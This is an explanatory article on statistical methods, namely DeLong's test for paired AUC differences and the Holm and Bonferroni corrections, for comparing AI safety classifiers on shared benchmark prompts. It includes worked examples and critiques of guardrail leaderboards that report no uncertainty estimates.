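# Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons in benchmark studies of AI safety classifiers: the Holm, max-T and DeLong procedures

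## What do these studies compare, and why do many comparisons produce false findings?

A safety classifier is a model that scores or labels text or actions as harmful or harmless, so that a larger AI system can block the harmful ones. Developers use them to screen what goes into a chatbot, what comes out of it, or what passes between an AI agent and its tools. Some are guardrail models trained for this one job, and others are general language models prompted to act as judges. Benchmark studies run many safety classifiers on the same labelled test items and rank them, which involves many pairwise comparisons. With enough comparisons, some differences will look real when they are due to chance.

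A method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988 measures the uncertainty in a difference in ranking quality. The Holm procedure, from 1979, and the max-T procedure then limit the risk of any false finding across a whole set of comparisons.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) used the Holm, max-T and DeLong procedures. Twenty-three models scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Of these instructions, 97 were ordinary user tasks, which count as harmless, and 35 were goals that an attacker might hide in the data an agent reads. Ray chose one model in advance, Gemma-2-9B, as the reference classifier and compared the other 22 with it.

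### From scores to error rates

The models in Ray's panel give each item a score, which should be higher for harmful items. The system blocks every item that scores at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. In an invented example with nine items, the four harmful ones score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

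| Block at or above | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.35 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Each row is an operating point. Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses or leave them as they were, and it can only raise false blocks or leave them as they were. (Nobody would choose 0.35 over 0.50 on these data, since it costs a false block and catches nothing extra.)

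Both rates matter, and a single accuracy figure can hide whether a classifier mostly flags harmless content or misses harmful content. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, tested moderation models on a set that was half harmful and half harmless, and found one that flags 85% of the harmless content. If a model like that caught every harmful item, its accuracy would be 57.5%. A model that flagged nothing harmless but missed 85% of the harmful content would have the same accuracy.

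The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows all the operating points at once. Its horizontal axis is the false-block rate, and its vertical axis is the share of harmful items caught, which is one minus the miss rate. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting one half. The nine invented items make 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The harmful items at 0.95 and 0.80 each score above all five harmless ones, the one at 0.60 scores above four, and the one at 0.30 scores above two and ties with one. The AUC is therefore (5 + 5 + 4 + 2.5) / 20 = 0.825. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

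AUC does not depend on the threshold. If all nine scores were halved, AUC would stay at 0.825, but a system that still blocks at 0.50 would let everything through. Some published methods for improving a model's safety answers do little more than shift scores in this way. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks for models that read both images and text, tried a number of methods on seven small models, and none of those that use a single model raised AUC by more than 0.001.

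Many guardrail models return only a verdict, safe or unsafe. The ROC curve then has one point between its endpoints, and the AUC is the average of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports ROC-AUC values that fit this formula for 14 guardrail models. The top model, Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the harmful items, and its accuracy implies that it passed about 54% of the harmless ones. The average is 0.69, the same as its reported AUC. The reported AUCs therefore describe each model at a single operating point and don't show how it would perform at other thresholds.

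### One comparison at a time

A contrast is a difference between two classifiers on one measure, such as AUC. Any contrast in a benchmark comes from a sample of items, so Ray would have gotten somewhat different numbers with another 132 instructions of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, calculated as the standard deviation of an estimate across imagined repetitions of the study.

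For Gemma-2-9B, Ray reports an AUC of 0.813 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.718 to 0.908. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the standard error is about 0.05. The 95% describes the method: if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. Statisticians call the interval pointwise because the 95% rate applies to one quantity taken alone.

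The best model in the panel reached 0.858, well inside that range, but this does not settle whether it is better than Gemma-2-9B. Answering that requires the standard error of the difference, which can be much smaller than the two separate standard errors suggest because both models were scored on the same items. An unusually hard batch would probably have lowered both AUCs and left the gap between them fairly steady.

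Suppose two classifiers have AUCs of 0.86 and 0.80, and the standard error of the difference is 0.03. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The observed difference of 0.06 is two standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.046. The 95% interval, from 0.001 to 0.119, also excludes zero. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding, which means accepting a one in twenty chance of a false positive when there is no true difference.

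### How false findings accumulate

One in twenty is tolerable for one comparison. Now let a study make *m* comparisons, none with a true difference behind it. Each has a 95% chance of giving no false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them give none is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times, and so

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^*m*.

Four tests already give 19%, an example that *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* uses for clinical trials with several treatment groups. For 22 comparisons with a reference classifier the figure is 68%. Ten classifiers form 45 pairs, which makes it 90%. In other words, if none of 22 classifiers differed from the reference, about two studies in three would still have a "significant" difference to announce, and every such announcement would be wrong. (The top score in a large field also tends to be too high,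 which is a separate problem.)

Real benchmark comparisons are not independent, though, because the classifiers are scored on the same test items. In a design like Ray's, they are also all compared with the same reference classifier. If the sample of items happens to make the reference look weak, all 22 other classifiers look better by comparison.

Sharing test items and sharing a reference classifier have different effects. If every classifier's AUC estimate has variance σ², and any two estimates have correlation ρ because of the shared items, then the estimated difference between a classifier's AUC and the reference's has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Any two such differences have covariance σ²(1 − ρ), so their correlation is one half, whatever ρ is. Shared items reduce the standard errors of the differences, but in this simple case the correlation between the tests comes from the shared reference.

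If the estimates are normally distributed, that correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 68% to about 44% for the 22 comparisons, and from 90% to about 63% for all 45 pairs among ten classifiers. The chance would drop to 5% only if all the tests were identical.

Correlation does not change the expected number of false positives, which is 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 either way. It concentrates them in fewer studies, so a study with any false positives has 2.5 on average instead of 1.6. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* describes the same pattern for treatments that share a control group. If that group does unusually badly by chance, one false positive is likely to be accompanied by others. In a benchmark, five classifiers that all "beat" the same reference are therefore weaker evidence than five separate results would be.

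### The familywise error rate

The comparisons whose errors a researcher controls together form a family. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in that family, so the 68% and 44% above are familywise error rates without any correction. A correction brings the rate down to a chosen level, usually 5%. (A more lenient approach limits the expected share of false findings among all findings.)

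A correction has weak control if it keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% when every null hypothesis in the family is true. It has strong control if it does so no matter which of the null hypotheses are true.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose a researcher first runs one overall test, at the 5% level, of whether all 22 classifiers equal the reference. Only if that test rejects does the researcher test each classifier separately, again at 5% and without correction. If all 22 do equal the reference, the overall test stops the analysis 95% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. But if 21 equal the reference and one is much worse, the overall test will almost always reject, and the 21 will then be tested without correction. If those 21 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among them would be 66%.

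We should expect some true differences between safety classifiers. The AUCs in Ray's panel ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and the models came from different developers and varied widely in size. Strong control is therefore the property to ask for, because weak control only limits false findings when no classifiers truly differ, which hardly anybody believes.

### What readers usually get

Published comparisons seldom include the numbers needed to correct for multiple comparisons. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

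The leaderboard of GuardBench, a collection of 40 safety datasets, ranks 15 models by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful items caught and the share of blocked items that are harmful. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B leads with an average of 86.38, ahead of its predecessor, version 3.0, with 85.51. On the English prompts alone, version 3.0 leads by 90.37 to 90.09. The leaderboard gives scores to two decimals but no intervals, standard errors or tests. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so comparing every pair on each of the leaderboard's six datasets means making 630 comparisons. IBM Research used the ranks in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, announcing that the company's models held six of the top ten places.

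HiveTrace, which runs another guardrail leaderboard, discloses more. It states in its methodology notes that the metrics are point estimates, that neither confidence intervals nor sample sizes are available, and that small differences in rank may therefore be statistically insignificant. Without that information, readers cannot work out which differences are small.

A benchmark with thousands of prompts can still give an imprecise overall score if a small dataset counts for much of it. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, covers 7,232 prompts, and its text mentions no confidence interval or significance test. The comparison was made in partnership with NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's own models. Its headline figure averages three datasets with equal weight, so XSTest counts for a third of the average, though it has only 450 prompts, 200 of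 them unsafe. If a classifier catches 90% of those 200 unsafe prompts, the standard error of that rate is about two percentage points.

Sometimes the missing statistics would change little. Harsh and colleagues wrote that Qwen Guard was "significantly outperforming" larger models, without testing the difference. With 43,393 harmful items, the standard error of its 84% catch rate is below 0.2 points, and the runner-up was nearly seven points behind. If the items are treated as independent, the lead would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. It does depend on a labelling choice, because Qwen Guard can also answer "controversial", and if that counts as safe, its catch rate drops to 47% and it ranks tenth. The missing statistics matter more in the breakdown by type of harm, where fourteen models in eight categories make 728 comparisons. The category for suicide and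 self-harm has 173 items, and the best model there leads Qwen Guard by 99.4% to 97.7%, a margin of three items.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* follows better practice by reporting differences in AUC with intervals. One combined score has a higher AUC than a single model on one benchmark, by 0.105 (0.077 to 0.135), and a lower AUC on another, by 0.036 (0.014 to 0.059). Each interval applies to one comparison and does not by itself account for how many comparisons are reported together.

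DeLong's method uses the scores on the shared items to estimate the standard error of each AUC difference. It also estimates the covariances, which measure how much the errors in any two differences vary together. Holm and max-T are separate procedures that adjust for the number of comparisons, which DeLong's method does not do.

The same division appears outside AI safety. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports three DeLong tests against a baseline model on shared test images, with Holm applied to the three p-values. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes the same pairing for classifiers of misaligned AI interactions, using DeLong to estimate the variance and Holm to correct two primary tests. Holm needs only the p-values, while max-T also uses the covariances and can therefore exploit the dependence that reduced 68% to 44%.

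## How does the DeLong procedure compare classifiers tested on the same prompts?

An AUC is an average over pairs of items, one harmful and one harmless, and its standard error is hard to calculate because many pairs share an item. The 35 harmful and 97 harmless instructions in Ray's study form 3,395 pairs, but a single odd harmful instruction affects 97 of them. Treating the pairs as 3,395 independent observations would make the standard error much too small. In *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) avoided this problem by calculating the standard error from the items instead of the pairs.

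### One share for every item

Suppose a benchmark has *H* harmful and *N* harmless items. For each classifier, a harmful item's share *u* is the proportion of harmless items that score below it, and a harmless item's share *v* is the proportion of harmful items that score above it. Ties count as one half. A harmful item with *u* = 1 outranks every harmless item. The worst value for a harmless item is *v* = 0, because it means the item outranks every harmful one.

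The AUC of classifier *r* is the average of either set of shares:

AUCᵣ = mean of *u*ᵣ over the harmful items = mean of *v*ᵣ over the harmless items.

An average of independent values has a familiar variance, namely the variance of the values divided by their number. The variance of the *u* shares divided by *H* therefore estimates how much the AUC depends on which harmful items happened to be in the benchmark. The variance of the *v* shares divided by *N* does the same for the harmless items. DeLong's estimate is the sum of the two. For two classifiers *r* and *s*, the same recipe with covariances gives

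*S*(*r*, *s*) = cov(*u*ᵣ, *u*ₛ) / *H* + cov(*v*ᵣ, *v*ₛ) / *N*,

where the sample covariances have *H* − 1 and *N* − 1 in their denominators. *S*(*r*, *r*) is the variance of one AUC. With 23 classifiers, *S* is a 23 × 23 matrix that holds 23 variances and 253 distinct covariances.

The contrast between classifiers A and B is *D* = AUC(A) − AUC(B), and its variance is

Var(*D*) = *S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B) − 2*S*(A, B).

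Dividing *D* by the square root of this variance gives the *z* statistic. If the true AUCs are equal and the sample is large, *z* approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the two-sided p-value is 2(1 − Φ(|*z*|)), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The matrix also shows how two contrasts with the same reference classifier, 0, vary together:

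Cov(AUCᵣ − AUC₀, AUCₛ − AUC₀) = *S*(*r*, *s*) − *S*(*r*, 0) − *S*(*s*, 0) + *S*(0, 0).

When all the variances are σ² and all the correlations are ρ, this equals σ²(1 − ρ), the value from the previous section. Variances and correlations are less uniform across real classifiers, so max-T uses the full matrix.

These formulas use only the order of each classifier's scores, so they can compare a classifier that returns probabilities with one that returns unbounded scores without putting the two on a common scale.

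### A worked example

Classifiers A and B score the same three harmful and three harmless prompts.

| Prompt | Score under A | Score under B | Share under A | Share under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

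The AUC of A is (1 + 1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.889 and the AUC of B is 0.667, a difference of 0.222. Averaging the shares for the harmless prompts gives the same two AUCs.

Under A, the harmful and harmless shares each have a sample variance of 1/27, so *S*(A, A) = (1/27)/3 + (1/27)/3 = 0.025. Under B, the harmful shares are all equal, with zero variance, and the harmless shares have a variance of 1/3, so *S*(B, B) = 0 + (1/3)/3 = 0.111. The covariance between the two classifiers is zero for the harmful shares and 1/9 for the harmless shares, so *S*(A, B) = (1/9)/3 = 0.037.

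The variance of the difference is 0.025 + 0.111 − 2 × 0.037 = 0.062, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.248. That gives *z* = 0.222 / 0.248, or about 0.89, and p is about 0.37. The 95% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.71.

Six items are far too few for the normal approximation. The AUCs in the table differ only because of the first harmless prompt, and without it both would be 1. The zero variance among B's harmful shares is not believable, because it arises only from the three harmful prompts happening to outrank the same two harmless ones.

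The theory behind DeLong's test guarantees normality only as the sample grows. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, mention a common rule of thumb that estimating an AUC precisely takes at least 100 positive and 100 negative cases, but they warn that such rules can overstate or understate the number needed. The test's false-positive rate seems to stabilize with fewer cases. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated pairs of fixed models with equal true AUCs, 20,000 times per setting. When the true AUC was about 0.86 and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.6, DeLong's test gave 4.5% false positives with 50 cases of each kind, and 5.0% with 100 negative and 200 positive cases. However, the simulated scores were continuous and normally distributed, and the cases were independent, which benchmark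 prompts often are not. A later section covers related prompts and small numbers of harmful items.

### Why pairing matters

The term −2*S*(A, B) accounts for the correlation between the two AUCs, which usually rise and fall together because both classifiers scored the same prompts. According to MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a manual for statistical software, ignoring this correlation inflates the standard error of the difference and makes the test too conservative.

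In the worked example, treating the two AUCs as independent would raise the standard error from 0.248 to 0.369 and the p-value from 0.37 to 0.55. Neither result is significant, but in a larger study the mistake can change the conclusion. For example, Gemma-2-9B has an AUC of 0.813, with a standard error of about 0.05, and the best model has an AUC of 0.858. Suppose the second standard error is also 0.05. If the estimates were independent, the difference of 0.045 would have a standard error of 0.071, and *z* would be 0.6. With a correlation of 0.8 between the estimates, the standard error falls to 0.032 and *z* rises to 1.4. With a correlation of 0.9, *z* is just over 2, which would be significant if this were the only comparison.

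Real comparisons can gain this much from pairing. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, compared two fine-tuned language models that predict dementia, using 853 people whom both models had scored. The AUCs were 0.849 and 0.839, and DeLong's test gave p = 0.235, which implies a standard error of about 0.008 for the difference. By a standard approximation, each AUC on its own has a standard error of roughly 0.018, so an analysis that assumed independence would have used about 0.026, three times too much. (The p-value has a different weakness. Each model was the best of 252 configurations evaluated on those same 853 people, and DeLong's test assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the pair.)

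Pairing helps more when the classifiers behave similarly. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared one reference model with nine others that identify past heart attacks from survey answers. The predictions of the tree-based models had correlations of 0.986 to 0.991 with those of the reference. For two models pretrained on other tabular data, the correlation was 0.83, and the standard errors of those comparisons were larger. For the same true difference, two guardrail models fine-tuned from the same base model on similar data can likely be distinguished with fewer prompts than two models with little in common.

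The covariance can also be negative, if one classifier does well on the prompts that the other gets wrong. Assuming independence would then make the standard error too small and produce extra false positives. Grolleau and colleagues describe the covariance in paired designs as typically positive, but there is no need to guess its sign, because DeLong's formula estimates the covariance from the shares alone.

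Two AUCs can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Readers often treat overlap as meaning no significant difference, which is an even stricter test than assuming independence. With standard errors of 0.05 each, the intervals stop overlapping only when the AUCs differ by 0.196, whereas the independence formula requires a difference of 0.139 and the paired formula, at a correlation of 0.8, requires 0.062.

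### Coarse scores, yes/no verdicts and perfect rankings

An AI judge that rates harm from 1 to 5 produces many ties. The formulas need no adjustment, because a tie counts as one half in a share and the covariances are calculated from the shares as before. The AUC, however, describes only the five-point rating and does not capture any finer distinctions the model could have made.

A yes/no guardrail is the extreme case. If it catches a share *c* of the harmful items and passes a share *q* of the harmless ones, its AUC is (*c* + *q*)/2, the mean of the two accuracy rates, as in the previous section. The item shares take only two values in each group. For harmful items they are (1 + *q*)/2 if the guardrail flags the item and *q*/2 if it misses it. DeLong's variance becomes

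*S* = ¼ × (*c*(1 − *c*)/(*H* − 1) + *q*(1 − *q*)/(*N* − 1)),

which is the ordinary variance of the mean of two proportions. The test remains valid with enough items, but it no longer tests ranking quality in any interesting sense. The rates themselves are more useful, and a later section compares them at the threshold that a system will use.

Comparing the AUC of a yes/no guardrail with that of a classifier with graded scores is riskier. In the worked example, suppose both classifiers block prompts scoring 0.5 or above and return only that verdict. A catches two of the three harmful prompts and passes two of the three harmless ones, so its AUC drops from 0.889 to 0.667. B catches all three harmful prompts and passes two harmless ones, so its AUC rises from 0.667 to 0.833. The ranking reverses even though the underlying scores are the same. A study that mixed the two kinds of output could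 not separate a difference between classifiers from a difference in format.

Researchers can often get around this when the model is open. Su and colleagues trained their models to end with a 0 or a 1, but used the relative probability the model gave to the two digits at that point as the score. The same method works for a guardrail model that writes "safe" or "unsafe", provided the researcher can read its token probabilities.

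Labels can have more than two ordered levels, as when annotators sort prompts into harmless, borderline and harmful. DeLong's method needs two groups, so a researcher has to decide which group to put the borderline prompts in. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2026) develops tests of the same type for outcomes with any number of ordered levels. One of its measures, the C index, is the probability that the item with the higher label also has the higher score, again with ties in the score counting one half. With two labels, the C index equals the AUC.

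An AUC near 1 causes a different problem. If a classifier ranks every harmful item above every harmless one, all the shares are 1 and DeLong's standard error is zero. The confidence interval then runs from 1 to 1, even though the sample doesn't prove that the classifier is perfect. If the classifier ranks 8% of all harmful prompts badly, a sample of 35 harmful prompts would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. If both classifiers are perfect on the sample, *z* is zero divided by zero. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the observed items, does not help, because every resample of perfectly separated scores is also perfectly separated.

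The approximation is already poor when the AUC is a little below 1. If 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts are ranked perfectly except for one harmful prompt that scores below ten harmless ones, the AUC is 0.999 and the 95% interval runs from 0.997 to 1.001, which exceeds the maximum of 1. Nearly all of the estimated variance comes from that one prompt. When several classifiers score this well on a benchmark, adding harder prompts would help more than using a better statistical test.

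### Nested models and fresh test data

The most cited objection to DeLong's test concerns nested models, where one model uses all of the other's inputs plus at least one more. Medical researchers face this when they add a new blood marker to an existing risk score. An equivalent case in AI safety would be comparing a weighted sum of two guardrail scores with one of those scores alone.

Vickers and colleagues, in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (2011), argued that testing AUCs from nested models has serious validity problems. In their simulations, DeLong's test gave far fewer false positives than the nominal 5% when the added marker was worthless, and it missed many markers that had value. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino reported similar results in 2012. As *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial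 Carcinoma* summarises their explanation, the AUC difference between strictly nested models is not normally distributed when the added marker is worthless. The marker's fitted weight shrinks towards zero as the data grow, so the two models rank people almost identically and the difference almost vanishes.

Chen and colleagues replied that the simulations had used the test outside its scope. DeLong's method compares two models that are already trained and fixed, on test data that played no part in the training. The simulations refitted the models in every repetition and then calculated the AUCs on the training data. A model tested on its own training data looks better than it is, and the method has no term for the variation that comes from refitting. (Demler and colleagues had themselves called this a misuse, so the disagreement was narrower than it may look.)

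The two sides were also testing different hypotheses. A standard regression test assesses whether the marker would have any value in a model with unlimited training data, while DeLong's test assesses whether one particular trained model ranks cases better than another. A useful marker can fail DeLong's test because the training sample was too small to weight it well.

For the first question, the critics recommend a likelihood-ratio or Wald test, the usual significance tests for a term in a regression. *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models* (2013) acknowledges that resampling can repair the AUC test, but still recommends the regression tests over it. The regression tests also have problems in small samples. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 60 negative and 30 positive cases, the likelihood-ratio test had a false positive rate of 10.3% at a nominal 5% level, and the rate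 fell to 5.5% only with 480 of each.

The reply is convincing for most comparisons of safety classifiers, because the models are frozen before the benchmark starts and researchers only want to know which one ranks prompts better. Even *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* accepts DeLong's test for two markers measured on the same patients, which is the closer parallel to two classifiers tested on the same prompts. The objection does apply when researchers tune a combination of scores on the benchmark's prompts and then report the gain on those same prompts. They should instead split the prompts, fit the weights on one part, and run DeLong's test on the other part with the weights frozen.

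If a developer trained a guardrail model on public benchmark prompts that are also in the test set, its AUC is probably too high. DeLong's standard error does not reflect this bias, so the confidence interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

### Checking and speeding up the calculation

The formulas are short but easy to implement incorrectly, for example by omitting the covariance term or matching one classifier's scores to the wrong prompts. Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked their implementation with a permutation audit, which runs the code many times on data with no true difference and counts how often the p-value falls below 0.05.

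One way to create such data is to rank all the prompts under each classifier, then swap the two classifiers' ranks on each prompt independently with probability one half. This removes any systematic advantage while keeping a pair of ranks for each prompt. Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels would also remove any difference, but both AUCs would then be about 0.5, so it would test the code only at an AUC that no useful classifier has.

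The audit found false positives in 24 of 400 draws (6.0%), compared with the 20 expected at a nominal 5%. The Monte Carlo error, which is the standard error due to the limited number of draws, was about 1.2 percentage points, so the result is consistent with correct code. The audit would also have exposed a large mistake, such as leaving out the covariance. If the AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.5, that mistake would reduce the false positive rate to about 0.6%, or two or three in 400 draws. An audit of this size could miss smaller faults, since code with a true false positive rate of 7% would pass about half the time. Using 20,000 draws would reduce the Monte Carlo error to about 0.15 points.

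An audit's result also applies only to the kind of data used in it. The heart study's test set had 88,413 people, of whom about 5,000 had had a heart attack, so a good result there is weak evidence about a benchmark with 35 harmful prompts. Researchers with a small benchmark should run the audit on their own scores, where it tests the normal approximation as well as the code.

That many repetitions can be slow. Comparing every person who has had a heart attack with every person who hasn't takes about 420 million comparisons per model, so 400 draws with two models would take about 335 billion. Sun and Xu published a faster algorithm in 2014 that replaces the comparisons with sorting, and Sun's *ROC Analysis Tool Based on DeLong's Method* (2015) provides code. A harmful item's share is the difference between its rank among all items and its rank among the harmful items, divided by *N*. Tied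 items get their average rank. In the worked example, ranking from the lowest score up, the harmful prompt that A scored at 0.4 is third overall and first among the harmful prompts, so its share is (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, as before.

The faster algorithm returns exactly the same standard error as the direct calculation, including a tiny bias. The bias arises because DeLong's variance formula leaves out a small term that matters less as the number of items grows. *Linearithmic and unbiased implementation of DeLong's algorithm* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a fast version without the bias. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, an unbiased estimator changed the false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, even with only 50 cases of each kind.

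## How does the Holm procedure decide which differences count?

The Holm procedure takes one p-value for each comparison in the family, whether from DeLong's test or another test, and determines which null hypotheses to reject. Each rejection counts as a finding. The procedure improves on the older Bonferroni correction.

### Bonferroni and the union bound

With *m* comparisons and a familywise error rate of α, usually 5%, the Bonferroni correction rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/*m*. At α = 5%, the threshold is 0.01 for five comparisons and about 0.0023 for 22.

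The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, justifies the correction. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If all five null hypotheses are true, each has at most a 1% chance of giving a false positive, so the chance of any false positive is at most 5%. If only three are true, the limit is 3%. The correction therefore has strong control, because the chance is at most 5% whichever of the null hypotheses are true.

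The same rule can be applied to the p-values instead of the threshold. The analyst multiplies each p-value by *m*, caps the result at 1, and compares this "adjusted p-value" with α.

### Holm's algorithm

Bonferroni uses the same strict threshold for every comparison, even after some null hypotheses have turned out to be clearly false. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxed the threshold after each rejection:

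1. Order the p-values from smallest to largest, *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*ₘ.
2. Compare *p*₁ with α/*m*. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing. Otherwise reject that null hypothesis and go on.
3. Compare *p*₂ with α/(*m* − 1), *p*₃ with α/(*m* − 2), and so on.
4. At the first p-value above its threshold, stop. That null hypothesis and all later ones stand.

Suppose a study compares five classifiers, V to Z, with a reference classifier, at α = 0.05.

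| Classifier | p-value | Holm threshold | Bonferroni-adjusted p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| W | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| X | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Y | 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Z | 0.21 | 0.0500 | 1.000 | 0.210 |

Uncorrected testing would accept four differences. Bonferroni accepts only V. Holm accepts V and W, then stops at X because X's p-value, 0.020, is above the threshold of 0.0167. This means the evidence that X, Y and Z differ from the reference is too weak, but it does not show that they are as good as the reference.

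The formula for the adjusted p-values is

adjusted *p*ᵢ = the largest value of min(1, (*m* − *j* + 1) × *p*ⱼ) for *j* = 1, …, *i*.

The smallest p-value is multiplied by 5, the next by 4, and so on, but an adjusted value can never be lower than the one before it. This running maximum reflects Holm's stopping rule. If Y's p-value were 0.022, multiplying it by 2 would give 0.044, which would look significant. But Holm would already have stopped at X, so Y would get X's adjusted value of 0.060.

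### Why the error rate stays below 5%

Suppose *k* of the *m* null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure reaches the first true one, it can reject at most the *m* − *k* false ones, so the threshold at that point is at most α/*k*. If the p-value is above the threshold, the procedure stops without rejecting any true null hypothesis. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the *k* true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/*k* or less. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most *k* × α/*k* = α.

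The researcher doesn't need to know *k*. In the earlier case of 21 classifiers that equal the reference and one that is much worse, the Holm procedure will almost certainly reject the one false null hypothesis and then test the next hypothesis at 0.05/21 instead of 0.05.

Closed testing also leads to the Holm procedure. For every subset of the null hypotheses, it tests at level α whether all the hypotheses in the subset are true. It rejects an individual null hypothesis only if it rejects every subset containing that hypothesis. One subset consists of exactly the true null hypotheses. A false positive requires rejecting that subset, so the probability of any false positive is at most α.

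Hommel (1988) notes that closed testing becomes Holm's procedure when Bonferroni is the test for each subset. Classifier W counts as a finding because every subset containing it is rejected. Subsets that also contain V are rejected because V's p-value is below 0.01, the strictest threshold. Subsets without V have at most four members, and W's p-value of 0.012 is below 0.05/4, so they are rejected too. The smallest p-value in the subset of X, Y and Z is above 0.05/3, so that subset is not rejected and X does not count as a finding.

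Five comparisons have 31 such subsets and 22 comparisons have more than four million, but Holm's shortcut never needs more than *m* steps. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) generalises the argument to other stepwise procedures. A limited form of weak control at each step is enough for strong control overall, provided the procedure is monotonic, meaning that rejecting more hypotheses never makes the others harder to reject.

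### What Holm gains over Bonferroni

The Holm procedure's thresholds start at Bonferroni's and only rise, so it rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. Holm gives an example with ten independent tests. Four null hypotheses are true, four effects are very large (six standard errors) and two are moderate (three standard errors). Bonferroni has a 0.439 probability of detecting both moderate effects, and the Holm procedure has a 0.565 probability. The gain comes from the four large effects, because the procedure usually rejects their null hypotheses first, which raises the thresholds for the remaining tests. If every effect were close to zero, there would be hardly any gain.

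This matters for benchmarks that include some obviously weak classifiers. Add a sixth classifier to the example with a p-value of 0.0001. Holm rejects its null hypothesis first and then treats the other five exactly as before. But if the sixth has a p-value of 0.5, W has to meet a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.0125, and it no longer counts. (Which comparisons belong in the family is therefore an important choice.)

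Holm also allowed for comparisons of unequal importance. The researcher gives each comparison a weight, divides its p-value by that weight, and compares the smallest result with α divided by the sum of the weights of the remaining comparisons. If X has a weight of 4 and the others 1 each, the procedure accepts V, X and W, in that order. The weights must be predeclared (fixed and recorded before anyone sees the results). Otherwise a researcher could give extra weight to whichever comparison narrowly missed its threshold.

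The procedure's guarantee does not cover the direction of a difference. Rejecting a null hypothesis of no difference means concluding that two AUCs differ, and naming the wrong classifier as better does not count as an error in the proof. Holm solved this by testing two one-sided hypotheses for each comparison, one for each direction. The example then has ten hypotheses, with one-sided p-values of 0.002 for V and 0.006 for W in the observed directions. The first two thresholds are 0.005 and 0.0056, so a study using this stricter guarantee could claim only V's difference.

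### Dependence and its cost

The proof uses only the union bound, which holds however the tests depend on one another, so the guarantee holds even when classifiers share test items, a reference classifier or a base model. Other procedures can reject more hypotheses but need extra assumptions. For example, Hochberg's 1988 procedure applies the same thresholds starting from the largest p-value, and it requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

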